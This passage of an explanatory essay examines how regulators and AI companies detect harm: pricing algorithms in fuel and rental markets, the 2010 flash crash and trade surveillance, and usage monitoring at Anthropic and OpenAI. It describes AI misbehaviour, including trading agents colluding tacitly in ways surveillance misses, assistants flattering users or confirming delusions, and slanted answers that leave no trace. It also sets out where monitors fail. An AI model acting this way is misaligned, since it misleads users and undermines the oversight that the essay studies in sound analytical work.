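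The contrast between stations with and without rivals is the best evidence that the software weakened competition. In the 2021 version, Assad and colleagues found no statistically significant change in margins at stations that adopted the software but had no rival in their postcode. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, these stations' margins should have risen too. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but the average margin rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank, when both did.

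The rise began only about a year after both stations adopted the software, which fits how slowly pricing programs learn in simulated markets. A regulator that tested the software during its first six months would probably have found nothing wrong. The stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with one of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station gains little from undercutting a rival that matches its price straight away.

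Some doubts about the cause remain. A brand that encouraged its stations to adopt the software may have changed other policies at the same time, and the software's estimated effect would then include the effects of those changes. Competitive sellers also match rivals' price cuts. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the stations or the software companies.

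They also don't know which stations bought the same program. In their own article about the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software. A monitor could also use the census to choose which stations to watch. If 20% of stations raise their margins by 15%, the national average margin rises by only about 3%, which ordinary changes in oil prices could easily hide.

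### Rents in the United States

Around 2005, landlords in the United States began using software that recommends a rent for each apartment. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, journalists reported in 2022 that the leading product, RealPage's YieldStar, draws on data that include the rents of other landlords who use it. So the first public evidence concerned the program's inputs, which nobody could have learned from a list of rents. White House economists estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that nearly one in four rentals in the multifamily sector used a RealPage algorithm.

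Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They collected adoption dates for the pricing software by hand from press releases, old industry surveys and managers' social media profiles. Their main difficulty was distinguishing between two ways the software can raise rents. It can help each landlord respond faster to changes in demand, or it can recommend the rents that maximise the landlords' combined profit. In a boom, both lead to higher rents and more empty apartments.

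Rents during a recession can distinguish collusion from pricing that responds more to the market. From 2008 to 2010, landlords who had adopted the pricing software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and filled more of their apartments. Coordinated landlords would have done the opposite, so the software made rents more responsive. In the recovery from 2014 to 2016, adopters charged more and had more empty apartments. A monitor that began watching in 2014 might have blamed collusion for all of this increase in rents.

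Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, adopters charged higher rents and had more empty apartments, which faster responses alone cannot explain. But rising costs across a neighbourhood could produce the same pattern.

They therefore estimated how tenants choose between apartments, and used the result to test two descriptions of the landlords' behaviour. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,500 a month. If its landlord maximises only its own profit, the model of tenants' choices might imply a markup of $300 and therefore a cost of $1,200. If landlords maximise their combined profit, the same model might imply a markup of $325 and a cost of $1,175. Nobody observes the true cost, but it shouldn't depend on facts that affect only the markup, such as how many nearby buildings compete for the same tenants. If the cost implied by one description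 varies with such facts, that description is probably wrong.

For users of the same software, the combined-profit description fit the data better. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two leading products before RealPage bought its rival in 2017, and the result for the merged company was not statistically significant either. The test shows only which of two descriptions fits better, and both could be wrong.

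Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of about 4.2 million apartments. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month across 4.2 million apartments comes to $1.26 billion a year. At a rent of $1,500, the increase is less than 2%, and no tenant could tell it from ordinary variation. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in a PYMNTS article that limited capacity can explain why the estimate is so small. Nearly full apartment buildings have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so landlords have little to gain from coordinating.

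Economists still disagree about what the landlords' shared data did. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that sharing information can change prices even when every landlord acts alone. The software's effect could therefore be measured against a market without it, or against one in which it pools data but advises each landlord separately. The $25 does not measure the software's whole effect on tenants, who also benefited from lower rents in the recession.

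Tenants began to sue RealPage and its customers in 2022. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court acknowledged that landlords had coordinated on pricing but refused to treat the case as ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal regardless of its effects. The landlords had started using RealPage's software at different times, had not communicated directly, had not always followed its recommendations, and had no way to punish those who didn't. The court therefore applied the "rule of reason", under which the effects on competition matter. This means the tenants need evidence of what would have happened without the software, which is the hardest kind to get.

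The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. Lawsuits by state attorneys general and cases against other software companies, such as Yardi Systems, were still open in February 2026.

### Markups across the economy

Both studies concern one industry in which researchers could identify who used the software. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, searched job advertisements for adopters across the American economy. They counted a company as an adopter if it advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned "pricing". Such jobs rose from a tiny share of all pricing jobs in 2010 to a peak of 1.5% in 2021.

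Between 2010 and 2023, markups, sales, employment and assets all grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing than at other companies. Adams and colleagues present these as correlations. Larger and more productive companies were more likely to adopt AI pricing, and their markups might have grown faster anyway. Job advertisements are also a rough guide to which companies set prices with AI. Deloitte posted the most AI pricing jobs (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026), but it is a consulting firm and may want such staff partly to advise its clients.

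Even if AI pricing caused the higher markups, collusion need not be the reason. Adams, Fang and colleagues can reproduce their findings with a model of a monopolist, which has no competitors to collude with. The monopolist uses AI to learn how much different customers will pay, then sets prices closer to the most profitable level. Some customers may pay less as a result. Lower production costs would also raise markups if prices stayed the same. A monitor of markups could detect all of these changes, but it would need data on costs and individual customers' prices to tell them apart.

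### The flash crash and a charge five years later

Financial markets can also have the opposite problem, where the harm is obvious but its cause is unknown. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. It recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes.

In September 2010, the two federal market regulators published their explanation of the crash. An investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to account for 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. When other traders began to pass contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites later research that high-frequency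 traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, amplified the crash but did not trigger it.

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with *spoofing*, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them. When other traders see many offers to sell, they expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels his offers. The authorities alleged that Sarao spoofed the same futures contracts on the day of the crash and contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016.

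His plea does not establish that he caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many days when no crash followed, and the fund company's huge sale would have put pressure on prices anyway. The trading record could not show how far the market would have fallen without him. The exchange already had his orders and cancellations in 2010, and a fairly simple program could have found the spoofing in them. Investigators had less reason to look for it then, because Congress did not explicitly ban spoofing until July 2010.

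### What market surveillance checks

Exchanges, brokers and regulators now routinely search trading records for known forms of abuse. Their programs look for spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them), for traders who secretly buy from themselves to fake activity, and for people who buy shares shortly before good news. A program usually raises an alert when orders match a pattern, and a person decides whether to investigate. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders in fast markets, so a program that flagged every large cancellation would produce mostly false alarms.

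Each of these monitors has only part of the record. Suppose a trader places deceptive sell orders for index futures on one exchange and buys the corresponding shares on another. The first exchange sees cancelled orders but no purchase that profits from them, while the second sees an ordinary purchase. If the trader uses a different broker on each exchange, neither broker can connect the orders to the purchase. A more capable model at either exchange would not help much, because finding the evidence requires comparing the two exchanges' records.

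After the 2010 flash crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that combines orders for shares and options from all American exchanges. It does not include futures, which a different regulator oversees, even though the crash began in futures. Combining records from different countries is even harder than combining them across American regulators.

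AI agents could divide the evidence further. If a hundred investment firms use agents built on the same model, each firm sees only its own agent's trades. The company that made the model may see what the agents read and wrote, but not what happened in the market. Even a complete record would not be enough if the surveillance programs searched it only for known abuses. Traders that tacitly collude by buying slowly, as in the simulations, leave no deceptive orders or secret messages.

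Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported in December that regulators were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. A language model can read far more messages than a human investigator, which should help catch traders who discuss their plans. Data on exposures, meaning how much a firm could lose if a price moves against it or a borrower defaults, are more useful against harms that involve no messages. They can reveal that many firms have made the same bet.

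### The Bank of England's warnings

Central banks worry about AI agents that harm markets without breaking any rule. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in her speech *Agents of change* (29 June 2026) that AI capabilities seem to be improving ever faster and that central banks should prepare for more surprises. She said that agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", The Business Times reported in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

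This is *herding*. Like a withdrawal in a bank run, each agent's decision to sell may be sensible for its client, but together the sales could cause a crash. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, Breeden also said that people cannot realistically be expected to check everything agents do.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also warned that AI trading agents might collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity (how easily investors can trade without moving the price), as Jakubowski reported on 12 November 2026 in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Hall had said in May 2024 that trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep*. Later in November 2026, the whole committee examined how agents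 at different institutions might react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

These are warnings about what could happen. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Breeden said in June 2026 that investors still mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. So there may be few real trading records that could reveal herding by AI agents.

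The Bank is studying the risk with simulations instead. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes tests that focus on herding. The Bank is also working on the question with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. As with the pricing experiments, the results depend on whether simulated agents react to a crisis as real ones would.

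Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised many of the same concerns in November 2026. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he also worried that legitimate agents could speed up bank runs by moving their customers' savings very quickly.

### What circuit breakers stop and miss

Circuit breakers, one of the guardrails Breeden mentioned, already exist in a simple form. If the S&P 500 falls by 7% from the previous day's close, American exchanges normally stop trading shares for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Individual shares have separate limits, based on their average price over the previous five minutes.

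A circuit breaker halts trading during a crash whatever the cause, so it would also work if AI agents set off the crash by selling together. The halt gives people time to find errors and buyers time to return. During the flash crash, a safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. They might have recovered without the pause, but the timing suggests that it helped.

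The market-wide breakers did not halt share trading that day, because their lowest threshold was then a 10% fall. Regulators later lowered it to 7%. A threshold that is too low can also do damage. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it halted trading twice. Many investors may have rushed to sell before the next halt.

Circuit breakers can be this simple because yesterday's price is a good substitute for the counterfactual. The combined value of 500 large companies rarely changes by 7% in a day. Last year's fuel margin is a much poorer guide to what this year's should be, since wages, demand and competition may all have changed. A breaker triggered by sudden movements would also miss steady overcharging. If the 3.2 cents per litre at German petrol stations had built up evenly over a year, margins would have risen by less than 0.01 cents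 a day.

Regulators can write simple rules for slow harms too, but the results are harder to predict. Under a new German regulation, petrol stations that used to raise prices seven or eight times a day now raise them once, at midday. Economists at DICE, a research institute in Düsseldorf, and at ZEW in Mannheim compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the regulation took effect. Prices had not fallen, and profit margins had risen significantly, especially on petrol.

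The economists needed only weeks of data because they knew exactly when the change had happened and which stations it affected, whereas Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software and when. But the new regulation applies throughout Germany, so there are no unaffected German stations for comparison, and four weeks of prices cannot show whether margins will stay high once drivers get used to the midday increase.

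## Observation: what the usage records of AI assistants have revealed

Unlike market regulators, companies that run AI assistants can read records of what people asked and what the assistant answered. They rarely learn what people did next. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published how they search these records and what they found.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its assistant, Claude, operate a computer. A single click on a website button looks the same whether the request came from a developer testing the site or from someone running a *click farm*, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

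AI companies typically monitor use with classifiers, which score one interaction at a time for known kinds of harm. A score leaves out the details that would reveal a click farm, and a classifier trained on known harms can miss new ones. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a post from February 2025, describe a method that Anthropic added to deal with both problems:

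1. A language model summarises each interaction. It compresses text and images that may run to the length of a book into a few hundred words or less, covering what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user is doing. The report cites typical interactions.
3. The model assigns the report to a level of harm, using written definitions and examples. Its instructions also tell it to flag clearly harmful use that the definitions don't cover.
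4. A person reads the most worrying reports. If a report seems right, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others before Anthropic warns or bans the user.

A report on a click farm would show hundreds of similar clicks on advertisements. No monitor could detect this harm from a single click, but even a fairly weak one could probably detect it from the report. The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions did not mention. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst misuse it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

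Anthropic's staff compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of single interactions with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole users highly reliable but give no figure, and say their quality is harder to measure because they involve more inference.

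Summaries that are good enough for catching spammers can also be useless for detecting slant in an assistant's answers. "The user asked about a tax proposal and Claude explained the arguments" may be accurate, but it does not show that Claude left out an argument it always leaves out. The method is mainly for finding users who misuse Claude. To monitor Claude itself, Anthropic would need summaries that recorded which arguments Claude gave and which it omitted.

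### Harm spread over many accounts

Because each report usually covers one user, a click farm with 500 accounts could escape notice if each account clicked only a few times. For such cases, Anthropic has another tool that groups conversations from many users by topic without showing analysts the individual conversations. *Clio* (2024) reports that this tool helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) adds that Anthropic compares suspicious signs, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical use.

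Researchers have since tried to combine evidence from different accounts while conversations are still happening. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests such a monitor on attacks that the researchers split across accounts and hid among harmless coding conversations.

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September 2026 announcement, Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and then deleting it is not sufficient, because sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts. It therefore began storing data for 30 days when it released the model Claude Fable 5. Many business customers objected, so Anthropic is introducing a system that lets them keep the data in their own cloud storage. Automated programs will search the data for signs of serious misuse and send any alarms to the customer's own staff.

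Thirty days of records may be enough to reconstruct a cyberattack, but many downstream harms take longer to appear. Margins at German petrol stations, for example, began to rise only about a year after rivals had adopted pricing software. Storing each customer's data separately may also split up the evidence, just as each stock exchange has only part of the trading record. Anthropic does not say whether its programs will compare data across customers.

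### A week of conversations with Claude

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used the topic-grouping tool to study a less obvious harm than spam. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could weaken someone's control over their own life:

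- *Reality distortion potential* means that the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that the government is plotting against them.
- *Value judgment distortion potential* means that the user hands moral judgements over to Claude, for example by accepting its verdict that a partner is "toxic".
- *Action distortion potential* means that the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending romantic messages exactly as Claude wrote them.

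They also looked for four conditions that might make such harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a separate check, the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that were rated moderate or severe for any item on either list. A weak monitor can therefore do much of the sorting when the evidence is in the conversation.

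| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% | About 300,000 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Severe potential for the other two harms occurred in less than 0.076% of conversations but more than 0.01%. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This is a rough estimate, because other assistants behave differently and attract different users. The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but a case that the person rated moderate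 and the model rated severe would count as within one level.

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. For software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%.

### What happened to people afterwards

A careful reader could recognise most of the severe cases from the text. In some, Claude answered elaborate stories of persecution with "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". The severe cases are therefore mostly action-level harm, spread thinly over many conversations. If such an answer changed someone's life, that would be downstream harm, which the conversation seldom shows.

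Usage records sometimes show harm that occurred after a conversation, because some users came back to report it. Several had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for such cases as a lower bound, since people who regret something may not return to tell Claude. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it, so they saw nothing to regret.

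For privacy reasons, the researchers examined each conversation separately and could not follow a person from one week to the next. A longer record would show more of what people did, but not whether Claude influenced them, because this study, unlike the persuasion trials, had no comparison group. Someone who already believed that the police were following him might have ended the relationship without Claude's encouragement.

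The same difficulty affects trends. Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, so the new models are an obvious possible cause.

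But the increase was gradual, over several months, and there are other explanations. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Better models also make fewer plain mistakes, so fewer people may leave feedback about them. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the feedback even if their number stayed the same. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Even with half a million conversations and a capable monitor, the researchers could not identify the cause.

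### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a company wants to step in whenever a conversation has severe reality distortion potential. Its monitor catches 90% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. At a base rate of 0.076%, a million conversations include 760 severe ones. The monitor flags 684 of them along with 9,992 others, so the share of its alarms that are correct is

684 / (684 + 9,992) ≈ 6%.

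With 100 million conversations a day, the monitor would raise more than a million alarms a day. If each took five minutes to check, the company would need about 11,000 people working eight hours a day.

A second check could reduce this number. If another model reread the flagged conversations, kept 90% of the severe ones and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, about 86% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two models may make the same mistakes. For example, both could wrongly flag a novelist who asks Claude to play a character in a conspiracy.

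The company could also concentrate on personal subjects. About relationships, 8% of conversations have moderate or severe potential. A monitor looking for these conversations, with the same error rates as before, would be correct about 89% of the time. It would probably do somewhat worse, because moderate cases are harder to tell from harmless ones.

False alarms matter less if the company only wants to know whether a harm is becoming more common. If the rate of severe conversations doubled, the monitor would flag 1.14% of all conversations instead of 1.07%, and two random samples of a million conversations would be enough to detect the difference reliably. But a small change in how people write could have the same effect by raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.07%. To find out which had happened, people could read about 400 flagged conversations from each sample. If the harm had doubled,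 the share of correct alarms would have risen from 6% to 12%.

Companies publish little about how often their alarms are wrong in real use. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably between these two figures, since spammers have less reason to appeal than people who did nothing wrong.

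### The update that users liked

User ratings are an easily collected indicator of outcomes, but people sometimes like the answers that harm them. In the feedback that Sharma and colleagues studied, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted distorted beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it.

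User ratings also contributed to GPT-4o's excessive flattery in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that month's update combined several changes, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

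Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. The company chose to go by the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

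Detecting the flattery took only about three days, probably because it was visible in single answers and a great many people were reading them. OpenAI's trial before the release had compared users who had the update with users who did not, but it missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like them more. A weak monitor told to look for flattery might well have found it in the same conversations. OpenAI has since decided to add tests for flattery, and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

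A milder form of flattery could take much longer to detect. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If an assistant slowly made users more dependent on it, there might be no single answer bad enough to provoke complaints, and users' ratings could keep rising.

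### How investigators find influence campaigns

People who run covert influence campaigns hide who they are, and their individual posts often look ordinary. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. Many Americans sincerely hold this view, and the operators posted the comments with links to genuine news stories, so a monitor that read a single comment would have found little to report.

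The users' histories contained more evidence. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese but asked it to write comments as if from Americans of various backgrounds. They also uploaded a report on how to set up social media accounts that the platforms would not detect.

For a second campaign, OpenAI looked at how accounts on X interacted. Several accounts had quoted the same post within a few hours, and all were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Some had apparently never posted anything written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI could connect them to the campaign only through their activity on X.

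Other investigations also relied on evidence from outside the conversations. The cases below come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), except that of the supposed journalist, which comes from NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026).

| Campaign | What helped to expose it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | "Argentinian" news pages that people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan managed | Facebook |
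| Pro-Russian articles on African news sites | A tip from Meta, and an author with no trace at his supposed university | Meta and public library catalogues |
| Batches of comments for a Russian network | Exact copies posted by seemingly unrelated accounts | ChatGPT's records, X and Telegram |
| Articles by a supposed American journalist | His Instagram account was based in Iran | Instagram |

A search program with very little intelligence can find exact copies of a text. Combining the records is harder, because the AI company has the prompts and the social media companies have the account data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly use several companies' models, so the prompts are also split among AI companies.

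Sometimes the AI company has only a small part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting its website. ChatGPT had not written the articles on the site. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Investigators found the rest of the campaign through the promotional posts, but they would not have had that lead if the operators had written the posts themselves.

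Refusing to help does not necessarily stop a campaign either. In October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. A monitor that read only the first conversation would have recorded the refusal as a success.

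All these methods depend on the operators disguising themselves. Investigators look for invented people, false locations and accounts that secretly act together. An assistant that gave slanted answers to millions of genuine users under its own name would leave none of these signs, even if it changed far more minds than the disguised operators did.

Showing that a campaign existed is also much easier than showing what it achieved. OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far their material spreads. In one case, an operator used a single prompt to generate seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. A monitor that read only the posts could not have predicted this difference, and even view counts do not show how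 many people changed their minds.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported its first campaign in Category 5. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The campaign probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly, which is better evidence of an effect than views or followers.

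The operators also wrote internal reports about their successes, but OpenAI could not confirm all the claims. In some cases, the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had not been involved. Readers of those reports would have had as much trouble as OpenAI working out what the campaign had actually changed.
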